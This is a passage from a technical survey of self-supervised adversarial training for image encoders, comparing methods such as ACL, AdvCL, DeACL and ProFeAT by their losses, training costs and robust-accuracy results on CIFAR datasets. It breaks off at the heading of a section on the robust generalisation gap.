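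$$-\log\frac{e^{0.9/0.5}}{e^{0.9/0.5}+2e^{0.1/0.5}}=-\log\frac{6.05}{8.49}\approx 0.34 .$$

Suppose the attack pushes the similarity to the partner down to 0.3 and leaves the negatives where they were. The loss becomes

$$-\log\frac{e^{0.3/0.5}}{e^{0.3/0.5}+2e^{0.1/0.5}}=-\log\frac{1.82}{4.26}\approx 0.85 .$$

If the task is treated as a multiple-choice question, the probability of the correct partner has fallen from 71% to 43%. The attack can raise the loss further by moving the view towards one of the negatives. If it raises the view's similarity to that negative from 0.1 to 0.5, the loss reaches 1.15 and the negative becomes the most likely partner. The weight update then changes the encoder so that it maps the perturbed view close to its partner again.

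RoCL, ACL and AdvCL all build on this attack and on SimCLR, but they differ in which views they attack and how they use the clean ones.

### RoCL

Kim, Tack and Hwang (2020), in *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, call the attack instance-wise, because it makes the network confuse one image with another instead of one class with another. Their method, robust contrastive learning or RoCL, takes a batch of unlabelled images and draws two distorted views of each, $v$ and $v'$. It attacks $v$ to obtain a third view, $v^{adv}$. All three count as positives, meaning that the encoder should place them close together. RoCL then minimises

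$$\mathcal L_{\text{con}}\big(v,\{v',v^{adv}\},N\big)+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{con}}\big(v^{adv},\{v'\},N\big).$$

When a view has several positives, as in the first term, the loss adds up their exponentials inside the logarithm, so a close match with one positive can make up for a poor match with another. In the example above, adding an attacked view at similarity 0.3 to a clean partner at 0.9 lowers the loss from 0.34 to 0.27, even though the attack succeeded. The second term avoids this problem because the attacked view's only positive is its partner. The parameter $\lambda$ controls the weight of this term.

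The user keeps only the encoder. Kim and colleagues tested it with a linear layer and reported robust accuracy comparable to that of supervised methods such as TRADES. Later measurements, given below, are much lower.

### ACL and its two sets of normalisation layers

ACL, the method that rescued pseudo-labelling with 500 labels, appeared in the same year. Jiang and colleagues compared three ways of putting attacks into SimCLR. The first attacks both views and trains only on the attacked pair. The second attacks one view and leaves its partner clean. The third, which became the standard version, keeps two streams:

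1. Draw two distorted views of each image.
2. Perturb both together, with five steps of PGD, so that the contrastive loss between them rises.
3. Compute one contrastive loss on the clean pair and another on the attacked pair.
4. Add the two losses with equal weight and update the encoder.

The two streams share every convolutional weight but have separate batch normalisation layers. Each of these layers rescales features using the mean and spread estimated from the training batches, then applies a learned scale and shift. Features from attacked images have a different mean and spread from those of clean images, so a single set of layers would average over the two and fit neither.

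Jiang and colleagues measured how much the separation matters by initialising adversarial full fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 from each encoder. The robust accuracies are for a ResNet-18 under PGD at 8/255.

| Starting point | Robust accuracy (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 49.36 | 79.90 |
| SimCLR, no attacks | 49.97 | 81.57 |
| Both views attacked | 50.12 | 78.68 |
| One view attacked | 52.11 | 80.82 |
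| Two streams (ACL) | 52.82 | 82.19 |
| Two streams, shared normalisation | 40.10 | 73.15 |

With shared normalisation, pretraining was worse than no pretraining. Training only on attacked pairs lowered clean accuracy below that of random weights. Jiang and colleagues had expected this, since a loss made up entirely of worst cases is too difficult for the encoder. Selfie, the best of the three puzzles, gave 49.83% robust accuracy in the same set-up, three percentage points less than ACL.

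At the end of training, the user keeps the encoder with the normalisation layers of the attacked stream. With those layers, linear probing gave 79.76% clean accuracy and 30.31% under PGD. With the clean stream's layers and the same convolutional weights, it gave 91.02% and 0.20%. Training the linear layer on attacked images raised robust accuracy to 44.22% with the attacked stream's layers, but only to 0.28% with the clean stream's. The same convolutional weights can therefore give an accurate encoder or a fairly robust one, depending on the normalisation layers. This doesn't remove the trade-off between accuracy and robustness, because a user would have to know whether an image had been attacked to choose the right layers.

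### AdvCL

RoCL and ACL got their best results when the final classifier also trained on attacked images. In *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2021) wanted an encoder robust enough for plain linear probing. They argued that robustness is lost between pretraining and classification because the two are different tasks, even when they use the same images. Their method, AdvCL, makes three changes.

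First, Fan and colleagues add the perturbation to the original image, because an attacker at test time perturbs the whole photograph and a heavily distorted view may show only a corner of it. The perturbed image serves as a third view, alongside two distorted views that are not attacked. Kim and colleagues had instead attacked randomly distorted views, because this gives more varied adversarial examples. The disagreement is part of a larger one about how strongly to distort images in robust training.

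The second change is a fourth view with only the fine detail of the image. A Fourier transform splits the image into frequencies, from coarse patterns to fine ones. AdvCL deletes those within a distance of 8 from the centre of the spectrum, where the coarse patterns lie, and transforms the rest back into an image. For a CIFAR image, this removes roughly a fifth of the frequencies, and with them the smooth areas of colour and shading, leaving mostly edges and texture. Fan and colleagues justify the extra view with two claims from earlier work, that fine detail helps networks generalise and that attackers mostly tamper with it. The second claim could also count against the idea, since an encoder that relies more on fine detail might be easier to attack.

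With $x_h$ for the fine-detail view, the contrastive part of the objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_x\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \mathcal L_{\text{con}}\big(v,\ v',\ x+\delta,\ x_h\big).$$

The loss uses each of the four views as the anchor and compares it with each of the other three, which gives twelve comparisons per image instead of SimCLR's two.

The third change adds labels that stand in for classes. A separate network, pretrained on ImageNet with a contrastive loss, turns every training image into a feature vector. A clustering algorithm groups the vectors, and each image's group number becomes its label. AdvCL trains the encoder to predict these labels as well as to match views, which should bring its task closer to classification. As with the other two methods, the user keeps only the encoder. No stage uses human labels, but the ImageNet network was trained on far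 more photographs than CIFAR-10 contains.

### How the three compare

Luo and colleagues tested all three methods with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using AutoAttack at 8/255. They also tested a version of AdvCL whose cluster labels came from a network trained only on that dataset. The first two columns of figures are for linear probing, and the last is for adversarial full fine-tuning.

| Method | Robust accuracy (%) | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy after full fine-tuning (%) |
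|---|---|---|---|
| RoCL | 26.12 | 77.90 | 45.02 |
| ACL | 37.62 | 79.32 | 49.46 |
| AdvCL, clusters from CIFAR-10 | 37.46 | 73.23 | 48.58 |
| AdvCL, clusters from ImageNet network | 42.57 | 80.85 | 49.97 |
| Supervised adversarial training | 46.23 | 84.35 | 48.96 |

Without outside data, the best of these encoders is 8.6 points less robust than supervised training and about five points less accurate on clean images. AdvCL as published closes more than half of the robustness gap, but that gain seems to come entirely from the ImageNet network. Without it, AdvCL is no more robust than ACL and loses six points of clean accuracy. That comparison comes from a team with a rival method, and a replacement network might need different settings. Even so, it provides no evidence that the fine-detail view or the attack on the undistorted image helps by itself.

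RoCL is also the clearest case here of a PGD score that overstates a method's robustness. When Zhang and colleagues tested the encoders under the conditions that Fan and colleagues had used, RoCL reached 39.54% under 20-step PGD but only 23.38% under AutoAttack, while ACL reached 42.87% and 39.13%. The gap between the two methods was about three points under PGD and nearly 16 under AutoAttack.

Reported accuracy also varies with the team that runs the experiment. ACL's robust accuracy in linear probing is 37.62% in one comparison and 39.13% in the other, both under AutoAttack. Jiang and colleagues themselves measured only 30.31%, even though they used a weaker attack. Differences of a point or two between methods therefore mean little unless one team ran both under the same conditions.

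After adversarial full fine-tuning, ACL and the two versions of AdvCL are within 1.4 points of each other. Whether pretraining helps at that stage depends on the baseline. Luo and colleagues compared ACL with a carefully tuned supervised model that scored 48.96%, and ACL was half a point ahead. Zhang and colleagues reported almost the same score for ACL (49.27%), but it led by three points because their supervised model scored 46.19%.

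The methods also differ greatly in training time. Luo and colleagues needed 32.7 hours to train ACL and 105 hours to train AdvCL on a single RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card. Zhang and colleagues reported 2.65 days of processor time for ACL, 3.18 for RoCL and 12.6 for AdvCL, though the AdvCL figure excludes training the ImageNet network.

### Why the attack may miss the class boundary

AdvCL's cluster labels address a weakness common to all contrastive attacks. The attack in pretraining makes the network mistake one image for another, while the attack at test time makes it mistake one class for another. Luo and colleagues note that robustness to the first may not fully carry over to the second.

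In a simple example, a feature vector has three entries, and a classifier predicts "cat" if the third entry is positive and "dog" if it is negative. A photograph of a cat has the vector (0.995, 0, 0.1), and for simplicity its partner view has the same one. One perturbation rotates the first two entries by 73 degrees and leaves the third alone. The similarity to the partner drops from 1 to 0.3 and, with the two negatives from the earlier example, the loss rises from 0.29 to 0.85, but the prediction is still "cat". A second perturbation only changes the 0.1 to −0.1. The similarity drops to 0.98 and the loss rises only from 0.29 to 0.30, but the prediction is now "dog". PGD on the contrastive loss will find the first perturbation rather than the second, so training makes the encoder more robust in a direction that the classifier doesn't use.

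This mismatch matters because actual encoders are far from resisting the contrastive attack perfectly. If one did, its features would not move, and no classifier on top of them could change its answer. Part of an actual encoder's training goes into keeping one cat distinct from another under attack, which doesn't help on a classification test. The projector may widen the mismatch, because the attack targets the projector's output while the final classifier uses the features before it.

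Kucer, Oyen and Kenyon (2021), in *On visual self-supervision and its effect on model robustness*, added the rotation task to supervised adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and varied which loss the attack was designed to raise. Without the extra task, robust accuracy at 8/255 was 44.69%. With it, attacks on the class loss alone gave 45.77%, and attacks on both losses together gave 48.11%, though clean accuracy fell slightly. Attacks on the self-supervised loss alone did much worse than the baseline. Kucer and colleagues attribute this to the network never having trained against the kind of perturbation used in the test. Replacing rotation with jigsaw puzzles gave a similar benefit. Neither task is contrastive, so the evidence is indirect, but it suggests that label-free attacks work better as a supplement to class-level attacks than as a substitute for them.

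### TARO: giving the attack a target

*Effective Targeted Attacks for Adversarial Self-Supervised Learning* (Kim, Ha and colleagues, 2023) introduces TARO, which aims each attack at another image because it can't aim at a class boundary without labels. TARO changes only the attack and can be added to an existing one-stage method. For each image, it looks for another that is similar and also confuses the network. It measures similarity by comparing the images' features, and confusion by entropy, which is high when the network's output is spread over many possibilities. PGD then moves the image's features towards those of the chosen target, rather than only away from those of its own partner.

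Methods without negative pairs, such as SimSiam and BYOL, gain most from this, because an untargeted attack on their loss can only push the two views apart. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, most directions away from a given point don't lead towards any other image, so the attack can greatly increase the loss and still produce features that no real photograph would have. Training against such examples teaches the encoder little about the perturbations that cause misclassification.

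A contrastive loss already gives the attack some guidance. In the worked example, moving the attacked view away from its partner raised the loss to 0.85, and also moving it towards a negative raised the loss to 1.15. The gradient therefore pulls the view towards other images in the batch, especially those it already resembles. TARO makes this pull explicit, so it adds less to a contrastive loss than to a loss that lacks the pull. Whether the pull is implicit or explicit, the target may show the same kind of object as the attacked image, in which case the perturbation crosses no class boundary.

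## Training on clean images first and adversarially second

One-stage methods train an encoder to recognise images and resist attacks at the same time. Zhang and colleagues separate these tasks into two stages. Their method, decoupled adversarial contrastive learning (DeACL), first trains an ordinary encoder with SimCLR, then uses its features as targets to train a second encoder adversarially. Neither stage needs labels.

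### The two-stage loss

The first stage runs SimCLR without attacks for 1,000 epochs (passes through the training set). The resulting encoder, with its weights frozen, becomes the teacher. The second stage trains a student of the same design, starting from a copy of the teacher's weights. For each image $x$, the teacher's feature vector $t(x)$ serves as a label specific to that image.

Write $f$ for the student and $d(a,b)=1-\mathrm{sim}(a,b)$ for the distance between two vectors, which is 0 if they point the same way and 2 if they point in opposite directions. Each update has four steps:

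1. Pass the clean image through the teacher to get $t(x)$.
2. Run five steps of PGD, of two levels each and with a limit of eight, to find the perturbation that moves the student's vector furthest from the teacher's:

$$\delta^*=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} d\big(f(x+\delta),\,t(x)\big).$$

3. Compute the loss, with $\lambda=2$:

$$\mathcal L=d\big(f(x),\,t(x)\big)+\lambda\,d\big(f(x+\delta^*),\,f(x)\big).$$

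4. Change the student's weights to lower the loss, and leave the teacher alone.

The matching term, on the left, pulls the student's clean features towards the teacher's. The smoothness term pulls its attacked features towards its own clean ones. (Zhang and colleagues call both terms "cosine similarity", but training minimises them, so they only make sense as distances.)

The loss is TRADES with the label taken out:

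| | TRADES | DeACL |
|---|---|---|
| The clean output should match | the true label | the teacher's feature vector |
| The attacked output should match | the network's own clean output | the student's own clean features |
| The attack moves the output away from | the network's own clean output | the teacher's feature vector |
| Weight on smoothness | $1/\lambda$ | $\lambda$ |

Unlike the TRADES attack, DeACL's attack doesn't need random noise to get started. The student rarely matches the teacher's vector exactly, so the attack has a direction from the first step.

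Suppose one student matches the teacher perfectly on a clean image, but an attack reduces the similarity between its attacked and clean features to 0.1. Its loss is 0 + 2 × 0.9 = 1.8. Another student has a similarity of only 0.8 to the teacher, but its attacked features keep a similarity of 0.9 to its clean ones. Its loss is 0.2 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.4. The loss therefore favours a student that matches the teacher somewhat less closely but has features that are more stable under attack.

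DeACL doesn't need negatives to prevent collapse. An encoder that gave every image the same vector would minimise the smoothness term, but it couldn't match the teacher, whose vectors differ from image to image.

### What the separation saves

Zhang and colleagues explain why training in two stages takes less computation than training in one. Compared with ordinary supervised training, self-supervised learning needs about $M$ times as many epochs because it has no labels to learn from, and adversarial training makes each epoch about $N$ times as slow because of the PGD steps. A one-stage method runs slow epochs throughout a long run, so it takes $M\times N$ times the computation of supervised training. A two-stage method has one long run of fast epochs and one short run of slow epochs, so it takes $M+N$ times. With their illustrative values of $M=10$ and $N=7$, the multiples are 70 and 17.

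*ProFeAT* (Addepalli, Dey and Babu, 2024), which introduces a later two-stage method, estimates training compute by counting passes of the training set through a network. ACL takes about 12,000 passes. DeACL takes 1,700, of which 1,000 train the teacher and 700 train the student. That is only about 40% more than the 1,210 passes for TRADES, which uses labels.

On one graphics card, DeACL took 0.45 days, or about 11 hours, to train a ResNet-18, compared with 2.65 days for ACL. DeACL was therefore 5.9 times as fast, which broadly agrees with the 7.1 times estimated by counting passes. Leaving out the teacher's passes would raise that estimate to 17 times, so the 0.45 days almost certainly include both stages.

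### DeACL's results

The figures below are from linear probing of a ResNet-18 at 8/255. Training time is in days of processor time.

| Method | CIFAR-10: AutoAttack (%) | CIFAR-10: PGD (%) | CIFAR-10: clean (%) | CIFAR-100: AutoAttack (%) | CIFAR-100: clean (%) | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACL | 39.13 | 42.87 | 77.88 | 16.33 | 47.51 | 2.65 |
| AdvCL | 42.57 | 50.45 | 80.85 | 19.78 | 48.34 | 12.60 |
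| DeACL | 45.31 | 53.95 | 80.17 | 20.34 | 52.79 | 0.45 |

DeACL beat AdvCL by 2.7 points under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, without AdvCL's ImageNet network and in about a twenty-eighth of the time. Its robust accuracy came within a point of the 46.23% that Luo and colleagues measured for supervised adversarial training, but its clean accuracy was about four points lower. On CIFAR-100, DeACL led AdvCL by only half a point in robust accuracy and by more in clean accuracy.

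Adversarial full fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 brought DeACL to 50.39% under AutoAttack and cut its lead over ACL from six points to about one.

DeACL's PGD score on CIFAR-10 is nearly nine points above its AutoAttack score, while the gap for supervised TRADES on the same network is under two points. A large gap usually means the loss surface is too irregular for a simple gradient attack to follow, so DeACL's PGD scores overstate its robustness.

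### Settings for the second stage

Besides saving time, separating the stages lets self-supervised learning and adversarial training each use the settings that work best for them. A one-stage method has to use one set for both. For example, SimCLR uses a weight decay (a penalty that pulls weights towards zero) of 0.00001, while supervised adversarial training, which overfits easily, needs about 50 times as much.

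Zhang and colleagues changed one setting of the second stage at a time, with these results on CIFAR-10:

| Second stage | AutoAttack (%) | Clean (%) |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 45.31 | 80.17 |
| Weight decay as in RoCL and ACL (0.000001) | 34.77 | 81.88 |
| Weight decay ten times the published value (0.005) | 24.80 | 55.76 |
| Projector added | 42.48 | 78.80 |
| Negatives added | 34.18 | 72.19 |
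| Strong distortions on clean and attacked images | 6.93 | 48.12 |
| Student starts from random weights | 44.63 | 79.47 |

Nearly every practice carried over from self-supervised learning made the results worse. The best settings were those of supervised adversarial training, which makes sense because the student has a fixed target for every image. Copying the teacher's weights into the student barely changed the final result, so the student learns from the teacher almost entirely through the target vectors.

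Zhang and colleagues concede that a similar search might also improve one-stage methods. It did so a year later, when Luo and colleagues' DynACL++ reached 46.46% accuracy under AutoAttack in one-stage training with carefully scheduled distortions. This was slightly higher than DeACL's published score, but DynACL++ needed about seven times as much computation.

The choice of teacher also affects robustness. DeACL reached 46.29% with MoCo v2, another contrastive method, 44.14% with BYOL, and 41.31% with Barlow Twins. The last two methods use no negatives, and Zhang and colleagues suggested that contrastive teachers tend to give more robust students. Addepalli and colleagues did not see this pattern when they varied the teacher of their own method on CIFAR-100. Students of BYOL and SimSiam were at least as robust as students of SimCLR. Only Barlow Twins did poorly in both experiments.

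### Why the student must not copy the teacher

The teacher has no robustness to pass on. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) tested seven ordinary self-supervised encoders on CIFAR-10, and under one of its PGD attacks their accuracy was between 0% and 0.03%. When Addepalli and colleagues adversarially trained a linear layer on top of an ordinary encoder, robust accuracy stayed at 0%, and Gowal and colleagues had found much the same with BYOL.

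An ordinary encoder's vector depends partly on faint patterns that carry information about the image but that an attacker can remove or fake. A robust student has to ignore those patterns, so it cannot work out the part of the teacher's vector that depends on them. It can either memorise that part for each training image or leave it unmatched.

Addepalli and colleagues give another reason, which applies even without attacks. SimCLR trains the teacher to tell individual images apart, so the teacher's last layer gives most weight to features that do this, and the features that tell classes apart may be weaker. A student that copies the vector as a whole mostly learns the dominant features and loses more of the weak ones.

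Addepalli and colleagues first tested this without attacks, on CIFAR-100 with a WideResNet-34-10, a network with about four times as many weights as a ResNet-18. A SimCLR teacher with 70.85% accuracy under linear probing produced a student with only 64.90%. A teacher trained with labels scored 80.86%, and its student scored 80.40%. To check whether the second teacher's higher accuracy explained the difference, they trained a weaker teacher with labels. It scored 69.96%, and its student scored 71.73%.

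They then added a projector on top of the student and trained only the projector's output to match the teacher. The student's features reached 73.14%, higher than the teacher's. The average similarity between the student's features and the teacher's fell from 0.94 to 0.19, while the projector's output kept a similarity of 0.92. A linear classifier on the projector's output scored 64.67%, almost the same as the student without a projector. The layer that copies the teacher loses accuracy with or without a projector, but when that layer is the projector, the user can discard it.

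### The same test under attack

Addepalli and colleagues repeated the experiment with DeACL's loss. They measured robust accuracy with GAMA, an attack that comes close to AutoAttack's results in much less time.

| Teacher | Projector on the student | Student: clean (%) | Student: robust (%) | Similarity of features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, no attacks (70.85% clean, 0% robust) | no | 50.71 | 24.63 | 0.78 |
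| SimCLR, no attacks | yes | 57.51 | 24.10 | 0.18 |
| TRADES, with labels (59.88% clean, 25.89% robust) | no | 54.86 | 27.17 | 0.94 |

The projector raised clean accuracy by 6.8 points and lowered robust accuracy by half a point. It lets the student imitate the teacher less closely, but it provides no information about which features survive an attack. The robust teacher improved both clean and robust accuracy, and its student was more robust than the teacher itself. This teacher was 11 points less accurate on clean images than the SimCLR teacher, but its student was four points more accurate on clean images than the SimCLR teacher's student.

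Addepalli and colleagues take this as evidence that a student does best when its teacher was trained for the same goal. But unlike the SimCLR teacher, the robust teacher learned from labels and trained against attacks, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these two differences. A self-supervised method also couldn't use the robust teacher, because training it requires labels.

*Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) compares many robust teachers in the supervised version of this set-up and finds that even the most robust can produce students with poor robustness. The usual explanation is that a small student can't match the robustness of a much larger teacher. The experiment above ruled out this problem by using the same architecture for teacher and student, so its result may not carry over to other pairs.

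### ProFeAT's losses and attack

Addepalli and colleagues tried training the student to match the teacher after the student's projector, where imitation does least harm, and to be smooth in its features, which the final classifier will use. This failed. With their usual weight on smoothness, the student had 59.72% clean accuracy but only 1.38% robust accuracy. With a much larger weight, the features collapsed.

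A likely reason is that the student can make attacked features similar to clean ones without becoming robust. If all its feature vectors lie in a narrow cone, even attacked features have a high similarity to clean ones, and the projector can magnify the small differences that remain. But the projector then magnifies the attacker's changes as well. In the same experiment, adding a smoothness term after the projector raised robust accuracy to 26.50%, which fits this explanation.

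Their method, projected feature adversarial training or ProFeAT, therefore applies both terms in both places. Let $P$ be the projector that the teacher used during its SimCLR training, now frozen and placed on top of both networks. With $\tilde x$ for the attacked image, the loss on features and the loss after the projector are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathcal L_{\text{feat}}&=d\big(f(x),t(x)\big)+\beta\,d\big(f(\tilde x),f(x)\big),\\
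\mathcal L_{\text{proj}}&=d\big(P(f(x)),P(t(x))\big)+\beta\,d\big(P(f(\tilde x)),P(f(x))\big),
\end{aligned}
$$

and the student minimises their average, with $\beta=8$. $\mathcal L_{\text{feat}}$ alone is DeACL's loss with a different weight. The attack has five PGD steps, as in DeACL, but pursues two aims at once:

$$\tilde x=\arg\max_{\|\tilde x-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\Big[d\big(P(f(\tilde x)),P(t(x))\big)+d\big(f(\tilde x),f(x)\big)\Big].$$

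It moves the student's projected vector away from the teacher's and moves the student's features away from their clean values.

The smoothness terms compare the student only with itself. Addepalli and colleagues also tried pulling attacked outputs directly towards the teacher's in both places. This raised clean accuracy from 61.05% to 65.34% but lowered robust accuracy from 27.41% to 22.40%. Zhang and colleagues had also found that DeACL worked worse with this kind of direct pull.

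The projector has to be non-linear. A single linear layer left the student about as far behind the teacher as no projector. It also matters which networks have the projector. When only the student had the frozen projector, clean accuracy dropped to 40.43%, probably because that projector had learned to produce SimCLR's vectors and not the teacher's features. When both networks shared a trainable projector, its output collapsed and clean accuracy was no better than without one. A new trainable projector on the student alone gave slightly higher clean accuracy (63.07%) and slightly lower robust accuracy (26.57%) than the published design.

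ProFeAT also gives the student more strongly distorted images than it gives the teacher. The table shows the results of adding the three changes to DeACL, separately and together, on CIFAR-100 with the WideResNet and the GAMA attack.

| Changes to DeACL | Clean (%) | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.90 | 24.66 |
| Projector | 57.66 | 25.04 |
| Stronger distortions for the student | 52.83 | 27.13 |
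| Combined attack | 51.80 | 24.77 |
| Projector and distortions | 62.01 | 26.89 |
| Distortions and combined attack | 55.35 | 27.86 |
| All three (ProFeAT) | 61.05 | 27.41 |

Adding the projector raises clean accuracy by five to nine points regardless of the other settings, but changes robust accuracy by at most about half a point. The gain in robustness comes almost entirely from the distortions, and the most robust student in the table has no projector.

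### ProFeAT against DeACL and TRADES

For the main comparison, Addepalli and colleagues retrained DeACL with their own SimCLR teacher and ran DeACL and ProFeAT three times each. They tested every encoder, including the supervised one, by linear probing. The PGD column again refers to 20-step PGD.

| Network and dataset | Method | Clean (%) | PGD (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | TRADES (supervised) | 83.74 | 49.35 | 47.60 |
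| | DeACL | 80.05 | 52.97 | 48.15 |
| | ProFeAT | 81.68 | 49.55 | 47.02 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | TRADES (supervised) | 59.07 | 26.22 | 23.14 |
| | DeACL | 51.53 | 30.92 | 21.91 |
| | ProFeAT | 53.47 | 27.95 | 22.61 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | TRADES (supervised) | 85.50 | 54.29 | 51.59 |
| | DeACL | 83.83 | 57.09 | 48.85 |
| | ProFeAT | 87.62 | 54.50 | 51.95 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | TRADES (supervised) | 59.87 | 28.86 | 25.72 |
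| | DeACL | 52.92 | 32.66 | 23.82 |
| | ProFeAT | 61.08 | 31.96 | 26.81 |

On the WideResNet, ProFeAT is about three points more robust than DeACL on both datasets, and its clean accuracy is four points higher on CIFAR-10 and eight points higher on CIFAR-100. If the methods were ranked by PGD alone, DeACL would come first in all four comparisons, ahead of TRADES and ProFeAT.

On the ResNet-18, ProFeAT's advantage mostly disappears. It is more accurate than DeACL on clean images but about a point less robust on CIFAR-10, and supervised training still gives the highest clean accuracy on both datasets. Zhang and colleagues tested a projector on a ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, which helps to explain why they found it harmful. Addepalli and colleagues argue that a larger student can imitate the teacher more exactly, including its faults, and so benefits more from a projector that absorbs the imitation.

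On the WideResNet, ProFeAT's robust accuracy is 0.4 points higher than TRADES's on CIFAR-10 and 1.1 points higher on CIFAR-100. Both differences are larger than the variation between ProFeAT's three runs (0.2 points or less), so an encoder trained without labels at least matched a standard supervised method here. However, there are now better supervised methods than TRADES.

The quality of the teacher accounts for some differences between papers. DeACL on a ResNet-18 scored 45.31% under AutoAttack in the original paper and 48.15% with Addepalli and colleagues' teacher. In a test with ProFeAT on CIFAR-100, a SimCLR teacher trained for 100 epochs had 55.73% clean accuracy, and its student had 20.86% robust accuracy. Training the teacher for 1,000 epochs raised these figures to 70.85% and 27.41%. Better features in the teacher can therefore make the student more robust, even when the teacher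 itself has no robustness.

### Two-stage training in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, Fang, He and colleagues, in *3SAT*, moved both stages into a single run. There is no frozen teacher. The encoder learns from distorted images with the BYOL loss, and a second loss penalises the distance between the embeddings of an undistorted image and its attacked copy. The weight on this adversarial loss depends on the epoch $t$:

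$$s(t)=\max\Big(0,\ \frac{t-W}{K-W}\Big),$$

where $K$ is the total number of epochs and $W$ is the length of a warm-up without adversarial training. With $K=1{,}000$ and $W=200$, the weight is 0 up to epoch 200, 0.5 at epoch 600 and 1 at the end.

The schedule helps prevent collapse. An image and its attacked copy look almost identical, so an untrained encoder can lower the adversarial loss by ignoring its input. Once the encoder has learned useful features, ignoring the input would raise the BYOL loss too much. On CIFAR-100, a warm-up of 200 epochs raised clean accuracy from 51.06% to 57.89% and AutoAttack accuracy from 24.96% to 28.04%. Longer warm-ups changed robust accuracy by about a point in either direction. On CIFAR-10, Fang and colleagues used no warm-up, so the adversarial weight rose steadily from the start of training.

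With linear probing of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, 3SAT reached 89.14% clean accuracy and 49.73% under AutoAttack, compared with 81.68% and 47.02% for ProFeAT. Training took 14.3 hours on one graphics card, less than half the time ACL took. Fang and colleagues compared 3SAT only with one-stage methods and left out DeACL and ProFeAT, so the comparison with ProFeAT here uses results from two papers.

The paper's most striking result, 93.55% clean accuracy and 66.79% under AutoAttack after 25 epochs of adversarial full fine-tuning, is much harder to accept. The AutoAttack score is 11 points higher than that of the best supervised ResNet-18 the paper cites. Every other encoder in the comparison scored between 45% and 51% after the same kind of fine-tuning. A score of 66.79% would also put a small network trained on 50,000 images above the large network that needed 100 million generated images to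 reach about 65%. The result rests on the paper's own experiments and needs independent replication before anyone concludes that self-supervised adversarial training has overtaken supervised training.

*Cluster-Guided Adversarial Perturbations for Robust Contrastive Learning* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2026) keeps the two separate stages but changes the attack. The robust encoder starts from the weights of the ordinary one. At the start of each epoch, it computes a feature vector for each training image, and k-means divides the vectors into clusters, whose centres guide the perturbations. As in AdvCL, the clusters are rough substitutes for classes. This could help with the mismatch between label-free attacks and class boundaries, a problem DeACL shares with one-stage methods. Recomputing the clusters each epoch keeps them up to date as the encoder changes.

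The same order of training is also used in domain adaptation, where a classifier has labels for one collection of images and has to work on another without any. *Unsupervised Robust Domain Adaptation* (2025) first adapts an ordinary classifier, then trains a robust student to agree with it on the unlabelled images. The student's predictions on attacked images are matched directly to the teacher's predictions on clean ones, although this kind of direct matching reduced robustness in ProFeAT. One possible reason for the different choice is that this teacher predicts classes, so its outputs contain little that the student does not need and copying them does less harm.

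*Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) skips the first stage by starting from existing pretrained encoders, including SimCLR, BYOL and DINO models, and tunes them adversarially for 20 epochs. The attacker in its tests has only partial access to the final system, so its robust accuracies aren't comparable with DeACL's or ProFeAT's. FARE, a method for much larger pretrained encoders, also uses the original encoder's clean features as targets.

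## How large the robust generalisation gap is and what may cause it

Papers on two-stage training mostly report accuracy on test images, which measures how robust an encoder is on new images but not how much more robust it is on its training images. Zhang, Tang and Cao (2024) measured both in *Self-Supervised Adversarial Training via Diverse Augmented Queries and Self-Supervised Double Perturbation*. They trained a ResNet-34, which has about twice as many weights as a ResNet-18, with DeACL's loss and a SimCLR teacher.

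### Measuring the gap

Measuring the gap requires labels, even though pretraining doesn't. Researchers train a linear layer on the encoder's own training images, as in linear probing, then attack the encoder and layer together on those images and on the test images. Both the encoder and the layer were trained on the same images, so either could have overfitted them. On CIFAR-10 the layer has only 5,130 parameters for 50,000 images, so most of the gap probably comes from the encoder. A stricter test could leave out labels and compare how far an attack moves the features of training and test images, but it wouldn't show whether those movements change any predictions.

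For comparison, *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2019) reports training and test accuracies for supervised adversarial training on CIFAR-10. The test accuracies match those of Mądry and colleagues' large network.

| Training and dataset | Robust: train (%) | Robust: test (%) | Robust gap | Clean: train (%) | Clean: test (%) | Clean gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
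| Self-supervised, CIFAR-10 | 75.59 | 56.55 | 19.0 | 89.12 | 83.32 | 5.8 |
| Self-supervised, CIFAR-100 | 52.98 | 30.68 | 22.3 | 60.27 | 51.44 | 8.8 |
| Supervised, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 45.8 | 54.2 | 100 | 87.3 | 12.7 |

The caption to Zhang, Tang and Cao's chart says the self-supervised gap is over 20 points on both datasets, but the plotted accuracies for CIFAR-10 differ by 19.0 points. The robust accuracies appear to come from 20-step PGD, because they match the paper's PGD results. Under AutoAttack, the same method scores 47.99% on CIFAR-10 test images, almost nine points lower. The gap under AutoAttack could be larger or smaller than 19 points, depending on how much the stronger attack lowers accuracy on the training images.

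Part of each robust gap exists even without an attack, because the encoder is less accurate on clean test images than on clean training images. On CIFAR-10, the attack lowers accuracy by 13.5 points on the training images and 26.8 on the test images, so it adds 13.2 points to a clean gap of 5.8. On CIFAR-100, it adds 13.5 points to a clean gap of 8.8. The robust gap is therefore larger on CIFAR-100 almost entirely because the clean gap is larger.

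Zhang, Tang and Cao describe the problem as similar to the one in supervised adversarial training, but the supervised gap in the table is nearly three times as large. The supervised network resists every attack on its training images, while the self-supervised encoder fails on a quarter of the CIFAR-10 training images and nearly half of the CIFAR-100 ones, so its robust accuracy has less room to fall on test images. The comparison is rough, because the networks differ and the supervised one had trained until it fitted its training images perfectly.

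### A large gap without robust overfitting

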